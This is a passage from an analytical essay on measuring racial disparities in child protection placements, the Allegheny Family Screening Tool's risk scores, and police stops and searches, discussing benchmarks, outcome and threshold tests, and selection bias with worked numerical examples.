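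NCCPR (2023) applied this argument to Drake's method, objecting that racism helps cause the harms he uses for comparison. Drake and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They reply that biased child protection decisions cannot cause infant deaths, whatever the other causes may be, and that if reporters and caseworkers were targeting Black children, the gap in child protection should be larger than the gaps in other harms.

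The reply works if racism raises infant mortality and maltreatment in the same way, for example by keeping Black families poor. Black children would then really be at greater risk, and an agency that responded to that risk would not be adding to the injustice. But some causes of infant death may be unrelated to how parents treat their children. If Black mothers receive worse medical care during childbirth, Drake should expect a smaller racial difference in maltreatment than infant mortality suggests.

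Another objection concerns neglect, which appears in 88% of the Michigan calls that Baron and colleagues studied. Overhage, Beyer and Iruka (2026) point out that some state laws count a parent's financial inability to provide for a child as neglect. The Center for the Study of Social Policy's *Systemically Neglected* (2025) argues more broadly that vague definitions of maltreatment leave room for bias. Where the law treats poverty as neglect, a higher rate of neglect among Black children can be accurate under the legal definition and still be a poor reason to remove them from their homes. Special education law, by contrast, does not count a learning difficulty as a learning disability if its main cause is economic disadvantage.

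If poverty-based definitions of neglect were the main explanation, the racial gap should be larger for neglect than for physical abuse. Barbarin (2020), in *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Child Protection System*, states that agencies disproportionately investigate African American families for neglect but not for physical abuse. But the national figures in the table show a larger gap for physical abuse (2.46) than for neglect (1.82). In Michigan, too, investigations of Black children more often include an allegation of physical abuse, and those of white children more often include neglect. Poverty-based definitions may still bring many families of every race into the system, but they are unlikely to explain the whole Black–white gap.

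A ratio can also match its benchmark when many of the decisions behind it are wrong. Suppose parents maltreat 200 of 1,000 Black children and 100 of 1,000 white children. An agency correctly identifies all 100 maltreated white children. It also identifies 200 Black children as maltreated, but 50 of them are safe, and it misses 50 who are maltreated. The official and true ratios are both 2.0, although the agency makes errors only with Black families. National averages can also hide local bias, as Drake and colleagues acknowledge. CICM, a research center at Drake's university, summarizes their study less carefully, calling claims that agencies place Black children at higher rates "untrue".

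### Comparing workers who get similar cases

Baron and colleagues avoid the need for an outside benchmark. They measure the *unwarranted disparity*, which is the difference in how agencies treat Black and white children who have the same risk of maltreatment at home. Let P be 1 if a child goes into foster care and 0 if not. Let Y* be 1 if the child would suffer further maltreatment if left at home (high risk) and 0 if not (low risk). The gap among high-risk children is

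Δ₁ = E[P | Black, Y* = 1] − E[P | white, Y* = 1],

and Δ₀ is the same difference among low-risk children. The overall unwarranted disparity is the weighted average

Δ = (1 − μ)Δ₀ + μΔ₁,

where μ is the share of all children who are at high risk.

Nobody can observe Y* for a child in foster care, because the child is no longer at home. The study addresses this problem by using Michigan's system for assigning cases. The hotline sends each call to the screener who has waited longest, and local offices assign cases to investigators in rotation. Strict and lenient investigators in the same office and year therefore receive similar children on average.

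Some investigators place almost no children outside the home. Among the children they leave at home, the share whom the agency investigates again is therefore close to the share of all children who are at high risk. The researchers plotted each investigator's placement rate against the rate of later investigations among the children left at home, separately for Black and white children. They then extended each group's line to a placement rate of zero, and did the same for screeners.

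The invented figures below are close to Michigan's and show how the calculation works.

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Placed in foster care | 40 | 30 |
| Left at home and investigated again | 140 | 165 |
| High-risk children, estimated from the most lenient investigators | 160 | 175 |
| High-risk children placed | 20 of 160 (12.5%) | 10 of 175 (5.7%) |
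| Low-risk children placed | 20 of 840 (2.4%) | 20 of 825 (2.4%) |

If 160 of the Black children are at high risk and 140 of them stayed at home, the other 20 were placed in foster care. The remaining 20 placements were therefore low-risk children. In this example, investigators place low-risk Black and white children at the same rate, but place high-risk Black children more than twice as often as high-risk white children.

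Baron and colleagues studied more than 200,000 allegations and found that a call about a Black child was 55% more likely to end in foster care than a call about a white child with the same potential for maltreatment. The difference is 1.1 percentage points, and the overall placement rate is 2%. White children were at slightly higher risk: 17.5% of those investigated were likely to face another investigation if left at home, compared with 15.5% of Black children. Higher risk among the Black children the agency investigates therefore cannot explain why it places them more often.

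This does not refute Drake's claim about reporting. Black children in the general population could be at greater risk, as he argues, while those reported to the hotline are at slightly lower risk than the white children reported to it. This could happen if people report Black families on weaker grounds.

Screeners sent calls about Black children to investigators 5 percentage points more often than calls about equally risky white children. Investigators then placed Black children 1.7 points more often than equally risky white children. Screeners account for only 13% to 19% of the final gap in placements, and investigators account for the rest, because most of the extra investigations that screeners order do not lead to placement.

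### A gap mainly in high-risk cases

The gap is much larger among high-risk children. Among all high-risk children reported to the hotline, 8.5% of Black children and 4.5% of white children went into foster care. Among low-risk children, the gap was about half a percentage point, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

If agencies were removing Black children from safe homes much more often than white children, the natural remedy would be to remove fewer Black children. But if agencies are leaving white children in dangerous homes from which they would have removed a Black child, they may be failing white children. Baron and colleagues favor this second interpretation of the disparity. They cite earlier Michigan research by Baron and Max Gross, which found that foster care reduced later maltreatment and criminal convictions and improved schooling for children whose placement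 depended on which investigator handled their case. They roughly estimate that lowering the placement rate for Black children to match the rate for white children would widen the racial gap in adult convictions by 10%.

The data are consistent with investigators giving families of their own race the benefit of the doubt. White investigators placed high-risk Black children 8.4 percentage points more often than high-risk white children, while Black investigators placed high-risk Black children 5.7 points less often. Most investigators in Michigan are white, so the overall placement rate is higher for Black children.

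Still, the low-risk gap matters more than its size suggests, because most children are at low risk. Among 1,000 Black and 1,000 white children reported to the hotline, about 137 in each group would be at high risk. A gap of 4 points among those 137 means about five extra placements of Black children, and a gap of half a point among the other 863 means about four. If the half-point estimate is correct, nearly half of the extra placements involve Black children who would have been safe at home. The study did not detect a gap among low-risk children, but it cannot rule out one of this size.

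The case for placing more white children also depends on foster care helping them. The Michigan evidence is encouraging, but Baron and colleagues note that research elsewhere has found widely varying effects. A family might do better with help at home. The conviction estimate also leaves out the harm that separation does to parents.

### What the design assumes

The workers' caseloads have to be comparable, so Baron and colleagues left out cases that offices do not assign in rotation, such as sexual abuse and repeat reports within a year. This and other exclusions reduced the screener sample from 558,434 calls to 206,570. The results may not hold for families who are reported repeatedly.

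The design also relies on the assumption that a worker affects later maltreatment only by deciding whether to place the child. This assumption fails if, for example, an investigator persuades a parent to get treatment. The researchers think such effects are small, since investigators recommended services without removing the child in only 6.8% of cases and few parents took them up. When they relaxed the assumption in several ways, the gap among investigated children stayed between about 0.7 and 1.8 points.

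Measuring maltreatment is harder. The study counts a child as high risk if the agency would investigate the family again within six months. An investigation requires someone to report the family and a screener to accept the report, so the measure includes any bias at those two steps. The study's results suggest such bias exists, because screeners accepted calls about Black children more often at the same measured risk.

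Baron and colleagues argue that biased reporting would make them underestimate the overall disparity, since it would make Black children look riskier than they are. But it could also make some excessive removal of Black children look like a failure to protect white children. Suppose a neighbor keeps reporting a safe Black family. If an investigator removes the child, the study may wrongly count the child as high-risk and protected by foster care.

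The researchers tried other measures, including later substantiated reports and later placement, and got similar results. These outcomes are more serious, but investigators decide them, so they could be biased too. The gap was also similar for calls from professionals, such as teachers and doctors, and calls from relatives and neighbors. This makes it less likely that one kind of reporter produced the result, but both kinds could share a bias.

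### National estimates and misrecorded race

Baron and colleagues examined 23 million investigations in 45 states to see whether Michigan is unusual. The federal data do not identify individual investigators, so the team calculated a range for the unwarranted disparity instead of a single figure. Their assumptions ranged from the children in foster care facing no greater risk at home than those left there to every one of them suffering further maltreatment at home. The resulting disparity was between 0.17 and 1.66 percentage points, so Black children had a higher placement rate at equal risk under every assumption in the range.

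The average across the possible answers was 1.22 points overall, 3.6 points in high-risk cases and 0.69 points in low-risk cases. The split between high and low risk is much less certain than the total. If investigators chose children for foster care at random within each race, the study's placement rates would imply a gap of 1.1 points in both high-risk and low-risk cases. If they made no mistakes about the children they removed, the gap would be about 6 points in high-risk cases and zero in low-risk ones. If they judged risk much better in one race than in the other, the high-risk gap could even be reversed. The national data are therefore good evidence of an unwarranted disparity, but the evidence that it lies mainly in high-risk cases comes largely from Michigan.

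The disparity also varied by place and shrank over time. The estimate was positive in 37 states and negative in eight, including Florida and Missouri. Nationally it fell from 1.9 points in 2008 to 0.76 in 2020, because agencies placed fewer Black children while the rate for white children barely changed. Most of the decline came in high-risk cases, so some of the Black children who stayed at home as a result may have suffered further maltreatment. An agency that tracked only the racial gap would still count the decline as progress.

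All these estimates rely on the race an agency records in its files. For *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (2024), Baron and the Michigan team linked child protection files to school records, where parents state their child's race. Investigators had recorded a different race for 9% of the white children and 11% of the Black children, usually "multiracial" or "other". The main Michigan study dropped children with those entries, so it missed any unequal treatment among them.

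Based on the race that parents reported, the gap among high-risk children under investigation was 8.3 percentage points, with a margin of error running from about 1 to 16 points. Misrecorded race hid about 24% of this gap. There was little sign that investigators were relabeling children to conceal bias, since the misrecorded Black children were slightly less likely than other Black children to face another investigation.

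The same paper simulated using a statistical prediction of each child's risk to remove the disparity. Lowering the risk threshold for placement by about 4% for white children would equalize investigators' decisions in high-risk cases, and lowering it by another 2% would also offset the screeners' bias. An agency could instead raise the threshold for Black children. Both policies would give high-risk children of each race the same chance of placement, but the first would remove more white children from their homes and the second would leave more Black children in theirs.

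## The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The Michigan researchers only simulated risk prediction in child protection, but Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it on real hotline calls since August 2016. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) hired a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology to build the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The team wanted to predict danger to children, but no file records that directly, so it had to predict a recorded outcome instead, mainly placement in foster care.

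### From a hotline call to a score

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the county uses the tool. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse or severe neglect. Screeners decide whether to investigate the rest, which mostly allege less severe neglect and make up about 85% of all reports. For each of these, the screener records the allegation, looks up the family's history and then runs the tool.

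The tool draws on county records about everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, jail bookings, juvenile probation, and treatment for mental illness or addiction. It does not use race. For each child in the home, it estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It converts this probability to a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest risk), and each score covers about 5% of the children in the developers' test data. Even among children who score 20, the county removes fewer than half.

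The screener sees a single result for the household, based on the child with the highest score. A score of 18 or more triggers an investigation by default, unless all the children are older teenagers. Only a supervisor can override this default. If no child scores above 12 and none is younger than seven, the tool recommends no investigation. Screeners and supervisors use their own judgment in all other cases. Investigators never see the score.

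### Why the builders chose placement

Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) includes a methodology report in which the tool's builders explain why they chose to predict out-of-home placement. Ideally, they would have followed children whom the county left alone after a report and counted how many came to harm. No such data existed, because the county had investigated about half of the reports. Deaths and near-deaths were objective but too rare, since only 21 children had died or nearly died more than 50 days after a report. The county's records of substantiation meant little for neglect reports. Placement was common enough to predict, since 13% of investigated children were placed within two years, and it showed that workers had been worried enough to remove the child.

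The first version combined two models. One predicted placement among children whom the county had investigated, and the other predicted a new report among children whom it had not. The builders separated the two groups so that the tool would not just reproduce screeners' past decisions. Both outcomes still depend on other people's decisions, since someone has to call the hotline to make a new report and an investigator has to recommend a placement.

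The county changed the target in late 2018, when it introduced a second version that predicts only removal. The change makes the score less sensitive to biased callers, although earlier reports are still inputs. The second version also dropped public benefits records as predictors and added birth records. Later updates kept removal as the target.

The builders also tested a model that included race. Black children made up 37% of the children in the data, but 56% of those flagged for automatic investigation when the model used race and 51% when it did not. Both models flagged the same share of the children who had died or nearly died, so the builders recommended leaving race out. They warned that other predictors, such as criminal records, would still carry information about race.

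### Removal as a measure of danger

Allegheny County DHS's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. A later report, Allegheny County DHS (2024), describes it more precisely as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order removal. The judge is a real check because the agency cannot decide a removal alone, but judges see only the cases the agency brings and rely heavily on its evidence.

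A tool trained on removals therefore learns any bias in the agency's decisions. In the earlier example based on Michigan, a model that predicted every placement correctly would rate Black children a third riskier than white children on average, even though they were in slightly less danger. Allegheny's investigators may behave differently from Michigan's, but testing the tool against Allegheny's own removals could not reveal such a bias.

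The builders therefore compared the scores with outcomes outside the agency's control. They matched reported children with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which had treated about a quarter of them. Among children who scored 20, the hospital had treated 3.14% for a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those who scored 1. For accidental falls, which have less to do with maltreatment, the rates were much closer, at 5.25% and 3.79%.

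These figures use each child's highest score from any report, including reports made after the injury. The builders partly dealt with this by looking at scores from the two years before a hospital visit, which averaged 15.0 for children treated for assault and 12.0 for children treated for falls.

They also found that the automatic investigation rule would have flagged 49% of the children who died or nearly died, but only 24% of children overall. This is weaker evidence, because many of those deaths and injuries happened before or at the same time as the report.

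Together, the checks are good evidence that the score tracks real danger to some extent. But the published comparisons combine children of all races. A score could predict injuries well overall and still be several points too high for Black children, which is the error critics fear most.

### What the tool would do alone

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened between August 2016 and May 2018 if the county had followed the first version of the tool automatically. They assumed the county would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, the range the tool labeled "high risk". After the county sent them corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in an *Extended Analysis*. The table gives the corrected shares of children investigated.

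| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, automatic investigations only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

Workers using the tool had a much smaller racial gap than the tool would have had alone. The size of the difference depends on the cut-off, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that 15 gives one of the largest gaps of any cut-off they tried. They chose it partly because relying on the tool alone would then have led to about as many investigations as the workers' decisions did, but in the corrected data it would have led to investigations of 59% of the Black and white children, compared with 47% under the workers' decisions.

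The original analysis also found the tool alone 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was better. Their measure of accuracy counted later removals and new reports, so it also depended on decisions by callers and the agency.

Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors to find out why they departed from the score. Workers complained that the score reflected a family's history with public agencies and ignored the seriousness of the current allegation. One caseworker wanted to screen out a family that scored 20 because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. Several thought the tool underestimated risk in families who paid for private therapy and so did not appear in county records.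 Five caseworkers said they took a family's race into account to adjust for biased reporting.

During the tool's first year and a half, a technical fault showed screeners some wrong scores, which gave researchers another way to study workers' judgment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They did not find that screeners followed the tool differently by race in a way that would have made existing disparities worse.

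### The ACLU's audit of design choices

The American Civil Liberties Union examined a later version of the tool using training data and model weights from the county. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* traces much of the racial gap to the decision to give each household the highest score of any child in it. When each child kept an individual score, Black and non-Black children were distributed similarly across most scores. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households and 20% of other households were labeled "high risk". Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children, so family size does not explain the difference.

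The county scores every child in a home because its screeners have to consider the safety of all of them. The screeners also told the tool's builders that the choice of which child a report named as the victim was often arbitrary. But because the rule uses the highest score, a report about a five-year-old who scores 5 can trigger an automatic investigation if a teenage sibling scores 18.

The ACLU's audit also questions the tool's use of juvenile probation and county jail records. At least one person had a juvenile probation record in 27% of Black households and 9% of other households. For county jail records, the figures were 65% and 40%. Families can never erase these records, however old they are. When the ACLU retrained the model without probation data, the model still gave a higher score to a child who was later removed from home than to one who was not 73.7% of the time, down from 73.9%.

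The county could therefore drop these records with almost no loss of accuracy by its own measure, but most of the racial gap would remain. In reports naming five or more people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 points. Without the predictors that record whether someone has ever been in jail, on probation or eligible for benefits, the gap was still 15.6 points.

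### How screening changed after the tool arrived

The county commissioned two evaluations from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University. According to Cheng and colleagues, the 2019 evaluation found a smaller racial gap in investigations but possibly a larger one in accuracy. Accuracy improved among the children the county investigated and may have fallen slightly among those it screened out. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that the gain in accuracy was clearest for white children.

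The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), compared about 20,000 children reported after October 2019 with about 31,000 reported before the county had any tool. Investigations rose by about 2 percentage points, mostly among children with the highest scores. Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 points for abuse reports, which do not go through the tool. Racial gaps generally narrowed, though some widened. The evaluation could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes and the COVID-19 pandemic.

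Rittenhouse and colleagues' study, published in July 2026, is the most detailed so far. Two of its three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county. The study covers 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the county began using the tool, screeners investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving white children. Afterward, the gap shrank by 3.3 points. Among reports with the highest scores, the gap shrank by 6.0 points, or 65%.

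The racial gap in removals also fell by about half. To check whether this was part of a wider trend, the researchers compared neglect reports with abuse reports. The estimated reduction was 1.7 points, but it was significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence is weaker than for screening.

The overall screening gap partly returned in later years, although the reduction among the highest scores lasted. The measured change also depends on the starting date. In the corrected Carnegie Mellon figures, which begin in 2015 and don't adjust for changes in the kinds of reports, the gap falls only from 7.8 to 7.1 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues' baseline starts in 2010, and they note that the gap was unusually small just before the tool was introduced.

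To check whether the gap had narrowed in a way that harmed children, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake. They called a report a false negative if the county screened it out and then removed a child within six months, and a false positive if the county investigated but did not remove a child in that time. They calculated both as shares of reports, so these rates differ from the error rates defined earlier.

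| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| False positives | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |

Both mistakes became less common in both groups. The percentage fall in false negatives was twice as large for white children (22% against 11%), which suggests that the tool mainly added high-risk white children to the county's investigations. However, false positives rose for children of both races among the highest-scoring reports, which the county investigates by default. Fewer investigations of these reports ended without a substantiated allegation, so some of the extra investigations may have found real problems that did not require removal.

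All these counts treat removal as evidence that an investigation was justified. Rittenhouse and colleagues concede that removal decisions may be biased, but argue that the tool was unlikely to change that bias, so changes over time are still informative. This is a reasonable defense of the trend, but it does not show that the 2.7% of reports counted as false negatives for Black children all involved children in danger.

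Experiments elsewhere avoid some of these difficulties. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly gave child protection workers access to a different risk score and measured the results partly with hospital records. Child injury admissions fell by 21%, and Black children had less contact with the agency. Only about 4% of the children in that agency's cases were Black, so the result may not carry over to Allegheny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports an experiment in Northampton County that randomized access to a score and found no evidence that it widened racial gaps. Placements rose among the highest-risk children, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

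### Why the county and its critics disagree

The county compares the tool with the screeners who worked without it. Erin Dalton, who directs the department, argued in an Associated Press investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center that workers should not have to make about 15,000 screening decisions a year with very poor information. Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* concludes that the tool is "reducing, not increasing, racial disparities". It cites earlier research that found an 83% reduction in the investigation gap for the highest-risk reports. The 2026 estimate is a smaller reduction of 65%.

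Critics use other comparisons. The ACLU compares the tool with versions the county could have built instead. Cheng and colleagues compare it with workers' decisions, to show what could happen if the county automated screening. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss that scenario as theoretical because the county never meant to run the tool without people.

The two research teams also seem to disagree about the effect of human judgment. Cheng and colleagues credit workers with narrowing the gap by overriding the tool, while Rittenhouse and colleagues think the gap narrowed because the automatic rule limited workers' discretion. Both can be right. Before the tool, screeners investigated high-scoring Black families more often than white families with the same scores, and a uniform rule reduces that difference. But a larger share of Black children have high scores. If supervisors never overrode the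 rule, children with equal scores would be treated equally, but 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children would still be investigated. Whether this is fair depends on whether children with equal scores are in equal danger, which cannot be determined from the removal label.

The county and the ACLU also disagree about what an investigation does. The county regards it as a possible route to help, so investigating more high-risk white families can count as progress. The ACLU regards it as a form of surveillance, and on that view the county has narrowed the racial gap partly by extending a harm to more families.

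### What the tool should have predicted

If Drake is right that Black children face more maltreatment and that officials mostly respond to it accurately, then removal is a reasonable label and Black children's higher scores are largely correct. Narrowing the racial gap in investigation rates is a success if the county had been treating equally endangered children differently, as Rittenhouse and colleagues' results suggest. Closing the gap completely would mean not investigating some endangered Black children, or investigating some white children who are at lower risk.

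Suppose instead that biased callers and caseworkers bring in Black families who are no more dangerous than others. Removal is then a poor label, and new reports, which the first version used, are a worse one. The tool should have predicted injuries serious enough for hospital treatment, whether or not a doctor suspected abuse. Several studies that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite found that doctors more readily report possible abuse when the child is Black, so their suspicions are a poor guide. A smaller gap would be a success if it came from sparing Black families needless investigations. The small fall in false positives is encouraging, although false positives rose among the highest-scoring families.

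In Michigan, the larger failure may be that investigators leave white children in dangerous homes. If Allegheny has the same problem, its removal records make those homes look safer than they are, and the tool scores the children too low. If the county assigned cases so that investigators' caseloads were comparable, the builders could have tried to predict harm among children whom the most lenient investigators left at home. Narrowing the gap by investigating more high-risk white children would then be a clear success, if the investigations led to effective protection.

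People who object that the law treats poverty as neglect would consider even perfectly consistent removals the wrong target. They would want a tool that predicts which families would benefit from housing, money or treatment and refers them for that help without an investigation. The racial gap would be a poor measure of success, because the county could close it by investigating more poor white families.

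## Police stops: measuring discrimination from police records

Police officers notice far more people than they stop, and they usually keep no record of the ones they let pass, whereas a child protection hotline logs every call, including those that screeners decide not to investigate. Anyone who wants to know whether officers discriminate must therefore compare the stops with something else, and different comparisons can give opposite answers.

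In the United States, an officer may stop and question a pedestrian on reasonable suspicion of a crime. An officer who believes the person has a weapon may also *frisk* them, which means patting down their outer clothing. Many studies use New York City's records of these stops because officers there had to fill in a detailed form for each one.

### Residents, people present and suspects

Suppose officers in one precinct stop 1,000 people, and half of them are Black. If Black people make up 25% of residents, officers stop them at three times the rate of other residents. If Black people make up 40% of the people on the street during patrols, the ratio is 1.5. If victims and witnesses describe 55% of crime suspects as Black, the ratio is 0.8, and officers seem to stop Black people slightly less often than crime reports would predict.

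All three ratios describe the same stops correctly. A researcher who uses one of them to measure discrimination has to assume that unbiased officers would stop people in proportion to that ratio's benchmark.

Population is the easiest benchmark to obtain. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, compared more than 60 million state patrol stops in 20 states with the driving-age population. Troopers stopped Black drivers at a higher rate than white drivers, and Hispanic drivers at a lower rate. The lower rate may reflect Hispanic drivers spending less time on the roads that state troopers patrol, rather than troopers favoring them. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, distrust population figures because police often stop people who live elsewhere. *Causal inference and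 racial bias in policing* (2024) argues for using mobility data, which track where people spend their time. Even a perfect count of the people present, however, would not show how they were behaving.

Crime data are a closer measure of conduct, but they bring back the problem of biased records. Andrew Gelman, Jeffrey Fagan and Alex Kiss compared New York stops with the previous year's arrests, by race, precinct and type of crime. Knox and colleagues calculated from the results that arrest rates could not explain 32% of the stops of Black people. Since earlier arrests may also reflect biased policing, the true share could be higher.

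The *veil of darkness* test, which Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway introduced in 2006, avoids these benchmarks. At 6:30 p.m. it is light in summer and dark in winter, and officers can't easily see a driver's race in the dark. If Black drivers make up a larger share of stops at that hour when it is light than when it is dark, race probably influenced whom officers stopped. The test assumes that daylight doesn't change who is driving at that hour or how they drive. It can miss bias that doesn't depend on seeing the driver, such as a decision to patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily.

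### Hit rates and inframarginality

Researchers can also use the *outcome test*, which the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1993. It compares how often decisions about each group turn out to be correct. For searches, the measure is the *hit rate*, the share of searches that find contraband. If the hit rate is lower for Black drivers than for white drivers, officers seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

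The hit rate is an average over everyone officers search, but a double standard changes who is searched only among people near the threshold for a search. Two groups can therefore have different hit rates under the same standard, or equal hit rates under different standards. Researchers call this problem *inframarginality*. In the invented figures below, officers can judge each driver's chance of carrying contraband, and drivers not listed have almost no chance of carrying it.

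| | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|
| **Same standard** | | |
| Officers search at a chance of | 15% or more | 15% or more |
| Suspicious drivers | 100 with a 50% chance | 100 with a 20% chance |
| Hit rate | 50% | 20% |
| **Harsher standard for Black drivers** | | |
| Officers search at a chance of | 15% or more | 5% or more |
| Suspicious drivers | 100 with a 20% chance, 100 with a 10% chance | 100 with a 30% chance, 100 with a 10% chance |
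| Hit rate | 20% | 20% |

When officers apply the same standard to both groups, the outcome test wrongly indicates discrimination against Black drivers. When officers apply a harsher standard to Black drivers, they search those who have a 10% chance of carrying contraband and let white drivers with the same chance go, but the test misses this discrimination because searches of both groups find contraband at the same rate.

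*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) proposes a remedy that also uses search rates. Its test indicates discrimination only if officers search a group more often *and* find contraband on its members less often. Among 56 California police agencies that made 2.8 million stops in 2022, the test indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 and against Hispanic people at 32. It avoids the false alarm in the table, because officers there search 100 drivers in each group. It still fails to detect the harsher standard, and it can raise other false alarms. Suppose that, under the same standard, another 100 Black drivers had a 16% chance of carrying contraband. Officers would then search twice as many Black drivers as white drivers, with a hit rate of 18% for Black drivers and 50% for white drivers, and the test would wrongly indicate discrimination.

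The *threshold test* is meant to estimate the search threshold, which is the level of risk at which officers decide to search someone. For each group in each police area, the records give a search rate and a hit rate. The researcher assumes a general shape for the distribution of risk within a group, then fits a statistical model to find the distribution and threshold that best reproduce both rates. If the thresholds are the same across groups, the test finds no discrimination, however much the hit rates differ.

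*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) applied the threshold test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found lower search thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers. In Raleigh, the simple outcome test had suggested, probably wrongly, that police discriminated against white drivers. The threshold test's result depends partly on the assumed shape of the risk distributions, which the records alone cannot confirm. The test can also wrongly indicate discrimination if search policies vary within a department.

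Some researchers have run the threshold test separately on stops in daylight and in darkness. This comparison assumes that a group's distribution of risk is the same before and after dark, but Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, show that with New York data the separate tests produce very different distributions. Their version uses one distribution for both and requires the threshold in darkness to be no higher than in daylight. It detects more racial disparities in New York. In a simulation they designed to meet both requirements, it found more of the truly biased precincts than the standard test but estimated the thresholds less accurately. The additional findings therefore depend on whether the assumption about how officers behave in the dark is correct.

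### People missing from the records

The economist Roland Fryer studied what officers do after they stop someone. In a 2019 paper, he found racial differences in less serious force, such as handcuffing or pushing someone against a wall, but no racial gap in police shootings among recorded encounters.

Knox and colleagues object that biased stops make such comparisons misleading. Suppose officers meet 100 Black and 100 white people committing serious crimes. They stop all 200 and use force against 20 in each group. Officers also meet 100 Black and 100 white people doing something trivial. They stop only the Black people and use force against five of them.

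The records then contain 200 stops of Black people, with force used in 12.5%, and 100 stops of white people, with force used in 20%. Officers appear to be gentler with Black people, although they used force on five Black people whom they would not have stopped if those people had been white. The white people in the records are all serious suspects, because officers did not stop the others.

A simple formula corrects the comparison. Let F_B and F_W be the shares of recorded stops of Black and white people in which officers use force. Let ρ be the share of the stops of Black people that officers would not have made if the person had been white. The effect of race on force, among the Black people in the records, is

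F_B − F_W + ρ × F_W.

In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the effect is 12.5 − 20 + 10 = 2.5 percentage points, or five of the 200 people. If the recorded rates of force were equal and ρ were one-third, a third of the force used against Black people would not have happened if they had been white. The same reasoning applies to shootings, so equal shooting rates among recorded encounters do not show that race made no difference.

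Knox and colleagues reanalyzed Fryer's data on less serious force, which cover about 5 million New York stops from 2003 to 2013. They did not estimate a corrected figure for shootings. In these stops, officers used force against Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times. If the stops were unbiased, about 10% of these uses of force would be due to race. If about one-third of the stops of Black and Hispanic people would not have happened had they been white (ρ ≈ 1/3), the figure is 39%.

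Knox, Lowe and Mummolo could calculate only a range for some quantities, because nobody can tell which stops were discriminatory. In the uncorrected comparison, officers handcuffed Hispanic people 0.4 more times per 1,000 stops than they would have handcuffed white people. The corrected range is 13 to 15. For Black people, the uncorrected figure is 3.9 and the corrected one is at least 15.5. Their *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a coding error had slightly changed the published table for Black people, without affecting the conclusions.

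The value of ρ matters a great deal, and there are two estimates of it. The first is 32%, the share of stops that arrest rates could not explain. The second uses hit rates from a study by Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff, in which 3.8% of comparable stops of white people and 2.5% of stops of Black people produced evidence of the suspected crime. If the stops of Black people that officers would have made anyway also had a hit rate of 3.8%, then at least 34% of the stops of Black people must have been extra ones, since 2.5 is 34% less than 3.8. The two estimates agree closely, but the first relies on arrests as a benchmark, and the second assumes equal hit rates in the stops that do not depend on race, which may not hold because of inframarginality.

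The correction also assumes that officers record every use of force and never stop a white person whom they would have let pass if that person had been Black. An officer might violate the second assumption by stopping a white person in a mostly Black neighborhood on suspicion of buying drugs. Knox and colleagues dropped all drug stops as a check and got similar results. Finally, the correction assumes that the Black and white people whom officers meet are in similar circumstances, once the researcher has adjusted for the facts on record.

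*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) uses outside data on whom New York officers encounter to estimate that an uncorrected comparison may understate the effect of race on the risk of force by a factor of ten or more. This figure reflects both the greater risk of being stopped and what happens after the stop. Calculating it requires a good estimate of the racial makeup of the people officers encounter, so the benchmark problem remains.

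### Replies to the selection argument

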